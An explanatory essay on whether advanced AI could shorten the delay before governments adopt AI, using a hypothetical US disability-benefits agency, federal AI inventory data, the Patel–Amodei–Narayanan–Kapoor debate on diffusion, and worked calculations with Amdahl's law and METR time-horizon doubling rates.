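# Whether advanced AI could automate the state's own absorption of AI

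## What it takes for a state to put AI to use

Governments seldom use a new technology as soon as it exists. They have to find money for it, buy it, check that it is secure, connect it to their existing computers and change how their staff work, which commonly takes years. Absorption is the process by which a state brings an available technology into routine use in its own work. The absorption lag is the time from when a capability becomes available to when the state routinely uses it. Artificial intelligence is unusual because a state might use it to speed up its own absorption. Much of the labor involved is reading, writing, analysis and programming, which AI systems can increasingly do.

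In 1990 Cohen and Levinthal defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize, assimilate and apply outside knowledge, and argued that what a firm already knows shapes what it can take in next. *Who Can Change Course* (2026), a review of research on national control over AI, extends the idea to countries with some caution, because citizens disagree about what the state should do and some institutional delays protect legitimate interests. Giving a disabled person two months to contest the loss of a benefit, for example, is not a waste of time, so eliminating all delay is not obviously the goal. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) adds that technical capability, organizational absorption and governance capacity evolve at different speeds, so a country can have excellent AI companies and a government that hardly uses their products.

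The lag is measured against what AI allows, so an agency could match the average insurance company and still be years behind. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* is about the separate gap between government and business. It raises the concern that US federal agencies are falling behind private companies, and that a growing gap would leave them unable to respond to dangers from AI itself.

The length of the lag depends partly on state capacity, a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. According to David Lewis's *State Capacity and American Power* (2026), the US government has lost much of this capacity. Federal spending, adjusted for inflation, rose from $733 billion in 1960 to $5.5 trillion in 2025, while the civilian workforce grew by about a quarter. Cuts have since reduced that workforce to levels last seen in 1966. Agencies filled the gap with contractors and grants, and Lewis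 judges that they are now good at making policy, buying and managing, but weak at delivering services themselves. A government short of programmers and technical managers has a great deal to gain from AI, but it needs those same people to bring AI in.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks of many steps with software tools and little supervision. Much of what governments call AI is simpler. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector systems into five types, ranging from hand-coded software to agents. Florida, Texas and California have used hand-coded systems to determine eligibility for benefits, and failures typically arose because programmers had coded a rule wrongly or distorted the policy in coding it. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which runs on a general-purpose language model, wrongly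 suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A chatbot of that kind only answers questions, whereas an agent can fetch a claimant's records from several databases, notice that a form is missing, write to ask for it and resume the case when the reply arrives. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that oversight must change as a result, because officials have to monitor an agent while it is working and be able to intervene.

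### Money and the ability to reorganize

The best-known theory of why some states absorb an innovation and others fail is adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. A state that wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs money to buy or build the equipment, and it needs what Horowitz calls organizational capital, the ability to change how its forces recruit, train and operate. The more an innovation demands of either, the more slowly it spreads. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book, great powers have an advantage with expensive innovations but often struggle with organizationally complicated ones.

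Horowitz judged a military's organizational capital by how broadly it defines its job, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without a regime change or a lost war. By his reasoning, an old organization with a narrow mission and no budget for experiments will struggle to change. Among his cases, nuclear weapons cost an enormous amount but require little reorganization, while suicide bombing is cheap but requires a great deal. According to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz used this need to reorganize to explain why older groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted suicide bombing while al-Qaeda did.

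Aircraft carriers demand both. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, retells their history as a warning to the United States. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was so committed to the battleship that it saw the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would help battleships aim. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

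Horowitz regards AI as an enabling technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon, and says his theory needs adapting to fit it. The distinction between buying and reorganizing still applies well. He notes that Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone video, was comparatively easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status or career. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, could have disrupted the existing order, and the US military did not fund its production. In a civilian office, an assistant that drafts letters resembles Maven, while an agent that handles whole cases is more like the X-47B because it changes most of the staff's jobs.

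A reviewer objected in a *Book Review* for the Yale Review of International Studies that Horowitz never properly defines organizational capital, which invites the circular argument that a state succeeded because it had the capacity and had the capacity because it succeeded. The reviewer also objected that the theory leaves out how badly a state wants the innovation, since North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies. Other critics argued in an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange that a terrorist group's size is a better sign of its rigidity than its age. These criticisms are fair and limit what the theory can predict. A practical way to avoid the circularity is to list in advance the changes that an adoption requires, then see which of them cause the delay.

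### Seven steps for one benefits agency

A hypothetical US agency that pays disability benefits wants AI agents to handle its claims. The agents would read each application, gather medical and earnings records, apply the eligibility rules and prepare a decision. Real agencies are moving in this direction. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists 367 AI systems, including some that help process benefits (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*).

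The agency first needs a budget. Federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers, so officials must guess what AI agents will cost and be able to do when today's products are long out of date. Valerie Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026), which draws on agency inventories and interviews with federal technologists, describes such forecasting as difficult and perhaps impossible. The Technology Modernization Fund can pay for projects more flexibly, but applicants must write detailed multiyear plans and generally expect to repay the money.

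Once it has the money, the agency still needs a contract to buy the service, and only a contracting officer, the official with legal power to bind the government, can sign one. That officer works under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which by Lewis's count has fifty-three parts and more than 2,000 pages. Such rules work best when the buyer can describe the purchase in advance. That is hard to do for an AI agent that handles claims, because its performance depends on the agency's own files and its maker may replace the underlying model during the contract.

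The agency must then get the system through security approval and testing. An authority to operate is the formal US approval that a system is secure enough to run on a government network, and cloud services also go through a program called FedRAMP. Both processes assess a system at one moment, and under an authority to operate, a major change typically triggers a reassessment. This suits a payroll program that stays the same for ten years, but not a claims agent that improves every few months. The agency must also test whether the agent gets claims right. If it wants to survey claimants about their experience, it may need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which Brookings says takes six to nine months.

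The agent then needs access to the records. Many are in legacy systems (old software that still runs an agency's essential work), and some are on paper. Lewis reports that when federal employees retire, staff working inside a Pennsylvania limestone mine process their claims manually, and that the Internal Revenue Service has spent thirty-five years on efforts to modernize an old computer system. If a claimant's earnings history is on a machine that no outside program can query, an agent can draft letters about the claim but cannot settle it.

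Even if all of that works, the claims office still has examiners and supervisors whose jobs assume that people read the files, so the agency has to redesign the work. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites Tangi and colleagues, who argue that governments benefit from AI only when structure, governance and culture change along with the tools. Ann Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, similarly identifies rigid hierarchies, excessive risk management and departments that work in isolation as the main barrier. The claims office's hardest choice is whether to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. If examiners reread every file, the office can work no faster than they do. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the Agriculture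 Department called the practice "untenable" because of cuts.

The decision must also be lawful. Administrative law in most democracies entitles people to reasons for consequential decisions, and claimants need reasons they can contest. An administrator can trace the logic of an ordinary database query that gives a strange result, but an AI system's grounds for recommending a denial may be hard to explain or reproduce. US policy sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, defined as those where AI output is the principal basis for a decision or action. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that Wirtschafter finds this definition extremely narrow. If an AI agent recommends a decision and a clerk signs it, the agency could conclude that the agent's output was not the principal basis and that the safeguards do not apply.

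Finally, the public has to accept the result. About half of Americans say they are more concerned than excited about AI's growing prominence, up from 37% four years earlier, according to Pew figures that Brookings cites. Benefits are a sensitive area. Highly publicized failures there in the Netherlands and Australia caused people financial and psychological hardship, and the Dutch failure contributed to the fall of a government.

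An agency rarely goes through the seven steps once, in order. A new model can require another security approval, and a change in who signs decisions can reopen the legal question. Congress, a contracting officer, security staff, managers, lawyers and ultimately voters control different steps, and any of them can stop the project. A pilot that stalls for long enough may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

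### How far US agencies had got by 2026

The United States publishes unusually detailed evidence on its own adoption of AI because the White House budget office (OMB) requires agencies to list their uses every year, under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 use cases, 445 of which agencies classed as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the high-impact cases.

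Growth looks fast, but the rate depends on which 2024 count is used. Government Executive compares the new total with 1,757 entries for 2024 and finds a 105% increase. Brookings uses a later, larger count for 2024 and finds 69%. Better reporting explains part of the increase. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started including research projects and that its actual use had not changed much. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as uses of AI.

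Adoption is also concentrated, with five agencies (Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice) holding 52.5% of the entries. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, midsize ones 48 and small ones five. Wirtschafter's interviews and data point to several causes of delay that match the steps above, including procurement and security rules, budget cycles, a risk-averse culture and public distrust. A shortage of talent contributes to all of them. Of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016, just over 1,600 explicitly mentioned AI skills.

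The stage each use has reached matters more for the absorption lag than the total number of uses. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries with deployment information are pilots or at an earlier stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* counts 1,818 that agencies have deployed or piloted, about half of the inventory. Outside firms helped develop 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies disclosed the developer, against roughly half of those not yet deployed. Wirtschafter suggests that agencies may be building more for themselves lately, or that they may be able to build prototypes but need contractors to put them into service. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information on how the agency was limiting the risks.

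Chatbots, however, have spread quickly by federal standards. A budget office official told an industry conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported giving at least one major AI chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Horowitz's theory would predict this kind of adoption, since giving employees a chatbot costs little and leaves the organization as it was. Uses that would reorganize an office are much harder to find in the inventory. At the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, 17 entries support service delivery and benefits processing.

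### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that AI could automate absorption has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, AI shortens the lag. For example, the disability agency gets claims agents into service sooner by using AI to draft its contract documents, assemble its security paperwork and translate its old code. In the strong version, the lag keeps shrinking as AI improves, so the state's use of AI keeps up with what AI can do.

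The weak version can be true even if the state gets no closer to the best available AI. Let L be the state's lag and d the time in which AI capability doubles on some chosen measure. The state then works with AI that is L/d doublings behind the best available. If the lag is 36 months and capability doubles every 12, the state is three doublings behind, which is an eightfold gap. If AI cuts the lag to 18 months while the doubling time falls to six, the state is still three doublings behind. To keep the gap from widening, L has to fall by at least the same proportion as d.

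That is a demanding condition, because the slowest step that AI cannot shorten sets a minimum for L. People disagree about whether any of the seven steps has such a minimum, and some hold that agencies are slow mainly because AI products cannot yet do the whole job. If the disability agency put its agents to work in one year where a similar project had taken three, that would support the weak version. The strong version needs a series of such cases, in which each generation of models reaches the claims office sooner than the one before.

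## The argument that capable agents would remove the delay, and the reply

If agencies are slow mainly because AI products cannot yet do a whole job, the absorption lag should shrink as the products improve, even if nobody reforms budgets or procurement. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers and executives on his podcast, made a similar argument about companies in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

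Patel compares adopting AI with hiring people. Companies hire all the time and pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, even though bad hires are costly and good candidates are hard to identify. He argues that an AI system as able as a person should be easier to take on. It could read all of an organization's files and messages in minutes and pick up what other copies had already learned there. An employer who had vetted one copy could start more without the risk of hiring strangers. So companies would adopt such systems faster than they hire people, and would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too small for that. He therefore rejected slow diffusion as an explanation, calling it "cope", and concluded that the models of 2025 could not do what human workers do.

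Patel thought AI still lacked the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argued that a human assistant needs no separate training run to learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, and that jobs are full of such small, local tasks. His own experience had led him to a similar view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site that June, he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for his production work. He expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

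Patel was explaining low sales, so his conclusion is about the models of 2025. The premise that matters for governments is that organizations would take on AI workers quickly if those workers were as good as people. Low revenue cannot confirm this, because revenue would also be low if the models were excellent and companies were slow to adopt them, so the premise depends on the comparison with hiring.

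That comparison has some weak points. Files help a newcomer only if they contain what the newcomer needs to know. Patel came close to saying so when he interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in February 2026 (*We are near the end of the exponential*). He suggested that AI had advanced so fast in programming because code records what a programmer must learn, and he did not know how many other jobs have such a record. A disability examiner who knows that a certain clinic always leaves a page out of its reports may never have written it down. Copying also spreads mistakes as readily as skills. And organizations are already set up to take on new employees, with job descriptions, supervisors and rules about what a clerk may sign. A new human examiner at the disability agency needs a background check and a desk, while an AI examiner needs an authority to operate,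 access to records that may be on paper, and someone with the legal power to approve its decisions.

### Amodei on what limits intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. He doubted both that such AI would transform the world within days and that it would add very little. An air force needs planes and pilots, he wrote, and more pilots do not help once the planes run out. He proposed similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

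He lists five limits, and all but the last, the laws of physics, affect the disability agency. The outside world can be slow, as when a claimant takes three weeks to answer a letter. Data may be missing, for example because a hospital has lost the records. Some things are too complex to predict, such as whether a back injury will keep someone from working two years from now. People also impose constraints, such as a claimant's right to appeal, through laws, habits and the behavior of governments.

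Amodei thought that many of these limits would loosen over time as intelligence made it possible to get around them. He suggested that AI might help improve the clinical trial system or help create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Amodei's essay but considered institutional and legal constraints more binding, so he expected slower progress.

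When Patel put the hiring argument to Amodei in 2026, Amodei answered that diffusion is "very real". He described fast exponential growth in what models can do, followed by a second exponential in their spread through the economy. His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Any developer can set it up easily, but individual developers and start-ups adopt such products many months before large companies do. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and compliance staff must approve the purchase, executives must justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers must plan the introduction for 3,000 developers. Amodei's hunch was that the kind of AI he described in 2024 was one to three years away. He guessed that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow a year or two later, but allowed that it might take five.

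Amodei sells AI, so his optimism about demand deserves some skepticism. His caution is easier to believe because he acts on it. He told Patel that Anthropic could not buy as much computing capacity as its growth curve implied, because a forecast that was off by one year could bankrupt the company.

In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and granted that policy is often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers. But he noted that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and predicted that AI would jam the pipeline unless legislators and regulators reformed it. Here he relied less than in his 2024 essay on the idea that intelligence would find its own way around institutions.

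### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out an opposing view some months before Patel's essay, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods, building products, and spreading those products through the economy, each with its own speed limit. The spread can go only as fast as people and organizations adapt, which took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came once owners, by experimenting, had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

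They also dispute, in effect, Patel's assumptions about files and copying. Much of what an organization knows is tacit, so AI may have to learn it separately in each place, and privacy rules may prevent one organization's lessons from reaching another. Learning is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm, such as wrongly denying a disability claim. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand their use on real roads.

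The history of electrification does not settle whether AI could speed its own absorption, because a capable AI agent might be able to redesign an office, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that gaining new knowledge about organizations often requires experiments on people, which societies probably will not, and should not, let anyone scale up rapidly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, and ought to, so a system cannot escape them by improving its own design. The claim about what ought to happen is separate from the prediction, since someone could agree that a claimant's right to a hearing should survive and still expect a government to weaken it.

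The prediction is conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will set the pace. They cite *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of the belief that superintelligence will eliminate such bottlenecks. That is unfair, because the essay lists laws and governments among the limits on AI. The actual disagreement is about how long those limits last. Kapoor and his co-authors are equally critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In their view, someone who says that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs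 should go on to ask how trials could be faster.

### A test of open-ended research

Kapoor and his coauthors also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment from mid-2026. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received each question along with six days, $3,000 in model credits, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The papers' authors then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

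They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well, though. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed their own broken computing environments, apart from one software bug that the team patched. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents' judgment was much worse. One set aside 42 hours to explore ideas but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments and wrote up negative results. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. Each used less than half of its credits. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected unread.

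The sample was only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The team repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, their account of the work in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they are known for a position in this debate. The result describes the models of mid-2026 and may not hold for newer ones, which the team plans to test, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

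Research is also unlike most government work, but the distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks carries over to the disability agency. If an agent translates an old payment program into a modern language, staff can run both versions on the same claims and compare the results. They have no such check for a plan that divides work between agents and examiners, and might not recognize a bad one for a year. AI should therefore be able to help rebuild software well before anyone can trust it to run a reorganization.

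An earlier experiment supports the more optimistic side. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where some credentials were stored. Publishing an app requires satisfying another organization's submission process, so it resembles a government project more than writing a paper does, although a federal security review is far more demanding.

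### Business and government over the same period

AI capability rose steeply during this debate. Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary computer software, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. He estimated the overall speedup from AI coding tools at 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

Most businesses had gained less from AI. In *The AI Revolution Is Running Ahead of the Workplace*, Rinehart (2026) judged in July that AI mattered in narrow categories of work but had not yet transformed the broader economy. In October, the chief economist of the asset manager Apollo Global wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry and that he saw no sign of faster productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist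 Says* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue nonetheless rose from about $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion during 2025. That is about one five-thousandth of the $50 trillion a year that Patel gave for human wages. Tenfold growth every year would close the gap in under four years, but Amodei expected growth to slow.

The US government's inventory of AI uses also grew fast that year, but its growth is hard to compare with Anthropic's revenue growth because an agency can list a chatbot for its whole staff as one entry. Agencies reorganized their work as rarely as most businesses did.

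Patel can attribute the near-zero benefit outside the technology sector to missing capabilities. AI is best at programming, and Amodei reports that many companies were so keen to use it there that they took shortcuts in their own procurement. In other jobs, on Patel's account, the models cannot yet learn enough of the work to bring much benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that capabilities rose sharply while that benefit stayed near zero, as one would expect if organizations limit the speed of adoption. They can also explain the fast adoption in programming, because software is easy to test and a programmer can change tools without reorganizing a company.

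The totals fit both explanations, so cases in which every buyer has access to the same AI are more informative. Start-ups and large companies could buy the same Claude Code, but the large companies were months behind. Missing capability does not explain that difference, so Patel was wrong to give diffusion so little weight, though he accepted in the interview that it might cause a slight slowdown. But a delay of months is far shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

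Government's extra delay is similar evidence. A federal agency can buy much the same models as a bank. If it starts using them years later, its budget cycle, security approvals, records and laws probably explain the delay more than the models do. Capability may still explain part of it, since an agent that works well on a bank's modern databases could be useless with benefits software written forty years ago.

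### When the adopter is a state

Patel's argument relies on competition, although he does not spell this out. A company that turns away good AI workers risks losing customers to one that uses them, and a start-up can organize itself around AI from its first day. AI can spread through an industry even if no existing company changes, because new companies replace the old ones. A disabled worker cannot take her claim to another agency, so the Social Security Administration keeps its caseload however slow it is, and it earns nothing extra by being faster. Voters can replace the politicians in charge, but the new ones inherit the same staff, computers and statutes.

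States compete, most plainly in war, and a military that falls behind may lose. Peacetime offices face little of that pressure, though slow adoption has dangers for them too. Anthropic's customers could also take shortcuts in procurement because the procedures were their own. But a contracting officer who skipped the Federal Acquisition Regulation would be breaking the rules that give the contract its legal force, however good the agent was.

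A government cannot easily start over either. A manufacturer could build an electric factory and close the old one, but a benefits agency has to pay everyone on its rolls each month while it changes. Congress could set up a new claims office designed around AI agents and gradually move cases to it, which is close to Amodei's idea of new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. The new office would still need the old one's records, and claimants would keep their rights to be given reasons for decisions and to appeal them unless Congress also changed those rights.

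## Which delays AI can shorten, with a worked calculation

Only some of the disability agency's delays come from work that an AI agent could do. A cognitive bottleneck is a delay caused by a shortage of labor for reading, writing, analysis, coding or coordination, which AI agents can supply. A political bottleneck lasts until people with power or votes agree. A legal bottleneck exists because a rule requires a particular person, procedure or waiting period. A physical bottleneck comes from buildings, hardware, energy, factories or the time it takes to train people in the field. AI agents can also draft a compromise for two politicians or schedule deliveries to a building site, but those delays still last until the politicians agree or the concrete sets.

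Most of the agency's seven steps mix these kinds. Preparing a budget involves analysis, such as forecasting what AI agents will cost and writing the case for them, and AI could do much of that in days. It also involves bargaining, because money for the claims office is money that another program does not get. A faster forecast will not change the minds of members of Congress who prefer the other program. The analysis and the bargaining are hard to separate, because each round of bargaining produces new proposals that need new calculations. The table gives a rough division for each step.

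| Step | Work that AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Forecasting costs, writing the justification | Agreement in Congress (political), the fiscal calendar (legal) |
| Contract | Drafting requirements, comparing bids | Required procedures and a contracting officer's signature (legal) |
| Security approval and testing | Assembling evidence, running test cases | An official's acceptance of the risk (legal) |
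| Records | Translating old code, matching data | Scanning paper, replacing machines (physical) |
| Redesign of the work | Planning new roles and procedures | Consent of managers and staff (political), training (physical) |
| Lawful decisions | Drafting reasons, checking them against the rules | Notice and appeal periods (legal) |
| Public acceptance | Answering questions, explaining the change | Voters' consent (political) |

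It can be hard to tell which kind of bottleneck is causing a delay. A manager may believe that the law requires three signatures when it requires only one, and her predecessor added the other two. That bottleneck is political, and she could remove it with a memo.

### A forty-month project

Suppose a project takes T months, of which C are cognitive work. If AI does the cognitive work s times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes this many months:

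T(s) = (T − C) + C/s

Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law, which they use for programs that can run only partly on many processors at once.

Suppose the agency's project takes 40 months, 24 of them cognitive work. AI that works ten times faster would cut the cognitive part to 2.4 months and the whole project to 18.4. AI that works a hundred times faster would cut the project to 16.2 months, saving only about two more. Because AI shortens only the cognitive work, the other 16 months remain however fast it gets, so the project can never go more than 2.5 times faster.

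Suppose that reform removes 14 of the 16 remaining months, for example by letting one security approval serve several agencies and by cutting out a second round of legal review. The project's minimum length falls to two months, and the maximum speedup over the original 40 months rises from 2.5-fold to 20-fold. The same reform would shorten the project by about a third without AI, from 40 months to 26, and by about three quarters with AI working ten times faster, from 18.4 months to 4.4. So as AI gets better at the cognitive work, reforming the rest shortens the project by a larger proportion.

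The speedup s is itself limited. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. But on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies of the agent would not have helped with the tasks it always failed. People also have to check the work. If checking takes a tenth as long as the work used to, the overall speedup cannot exceed ten, even if the agent finishes instantly.

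### How far behind the agency would be

If the agency's AI lags the best available AI by L months and capability doubles every d months, the best available AI is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the agency's. The next table applies this formula to the 40-month project with a doubling time of four months.

| Case | Lag in months | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor reform | 40 | 1,024-fold |
| Reform only | 26 | about 90-fold |
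| AI, ten times faster | 18.4 | about 24-fold |
| AI, unlimited speed | 16 | 16-fold |
| Reform and AI, ten times faster | 4.4 | about 2-fold |

The formula assumes that the agency keeps using the AI that existed when the project began. If the contract lets the supplier swap in newer models, the lag after the first launch is only the time needed to approve a swap, which could be much shorter. The fixed 16 months also matter more when AI progress accelerates. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the gap at a 16-month lag would grow from 16-fold to 256-fold, even though the agency was no slower.

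Four months is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time of AI's 50% time horizon, a well-known measure from METR. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it has an even chance of success. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different benchmark, estimates 4.8 months.

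The gap depends heavily on which of these figures is used. A 40-month lag is about a 74-fold gap if capability doubles every 196 days and about a 13,000-fold gap if it doubles every 89. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reran METR's calculation, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. So, for a given period and set of tasks, the doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon.

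Task difficulty does not rise in proportion to the time horizon, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 1,024-fold gap in task length does not mean the newer AI is 1,024 times more useful to a claims office.

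METR's tasks also differ from much office work, which depends on earlier conversations and involves other people. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, and the people METR timed had no more background than a new hire. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results from METR's broader tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes a press account of those results. Models still improved exponentially on some measures, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

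Progress may also be slower on messy office work of this kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures sped up around the time that reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that tasks with hard-to-verify answers may not have sped up as much. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark implied horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google did. Those ratios are rough because Naam's benchmark figures are converted from another index. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. If capability at messy office work doubled every 12 months, a 40-month lag would leave the agency about tenfold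 behind instead of 1,024-fold.

How much a delay matters depends on the task. An AI system that can decide routine disability claims correctly is useful even if a much better one exists. A two-year delay is a far greater concern for an agency defending its computers against attackers who use the newest AI.

### Steps that overlap and queues that grow

The formula adds up steps as if they happened one after another, but agencies do some of them at the same time. Suppose programmers spend 10 of the 24 cognitive months converting old records while the agency waits for Congress to pass its budget. If agents convert the records in a week, the agency still waits those 10 months. Speeding up cognitive work can therefore save at most 14 months, and the shortest possible project length rises from 16 months to 26. Before it pays for faster work, the agency needs to know which work is delaying the rest.

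An agency can also save time by overlapping its waits. If two waits last eight months each, starting them together instead of one after the other saves eight months. Staff often start one late because they have not had time to prepare the paperwork, and AI could prepare both sets at once. This works only where neither step depends on the other's result. For example, a contracting officer cannot commit money before Congress provides it, and a security reviewer cannot assess a system before someone configures it. Better paperwork could also shorten a wait. If a reviewer takes two months to answer and sends incomplete files back, submitting a complete file the first time saves a round of review.

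Some cognitive work splits easily among many agents. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could do one each. Disability claims are similar, since one claimant's file seldom affects another's. Repairing the old payment program is different, because each fix can expose a problem that nobody could have seen until then. Adding agents would therefore speed up work on a backlog of claims more than it would speed up the repair.

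Faster drafting can lengthen a delay by sending more work to the next office. Suppose a security office can review 100 submissions a month and receives 90. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one desk and random arrivals and review times, the average submission spends 1/(100 − 90) of a month there, or about three days. If agencies use AI to write 10% more submissions, arrivals rise to 99 a month and the average time rises to a full month. Above 100, the backlog keeps growing. The public can also cause this by using AI to file more submissions, a surge called agentic flooding. In the formula, time spent in these queues counts toward T − C, the part AI does not speed up, so T − C can rise as s does. If the queues added eight months to the 40-month project, a tenfold speedup of the work AI can do would shorten the project to 26.4 months instead of 18.4. Reviewers could use AI too,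 if the law lets them rely on it.

### Physical barriers and military drones

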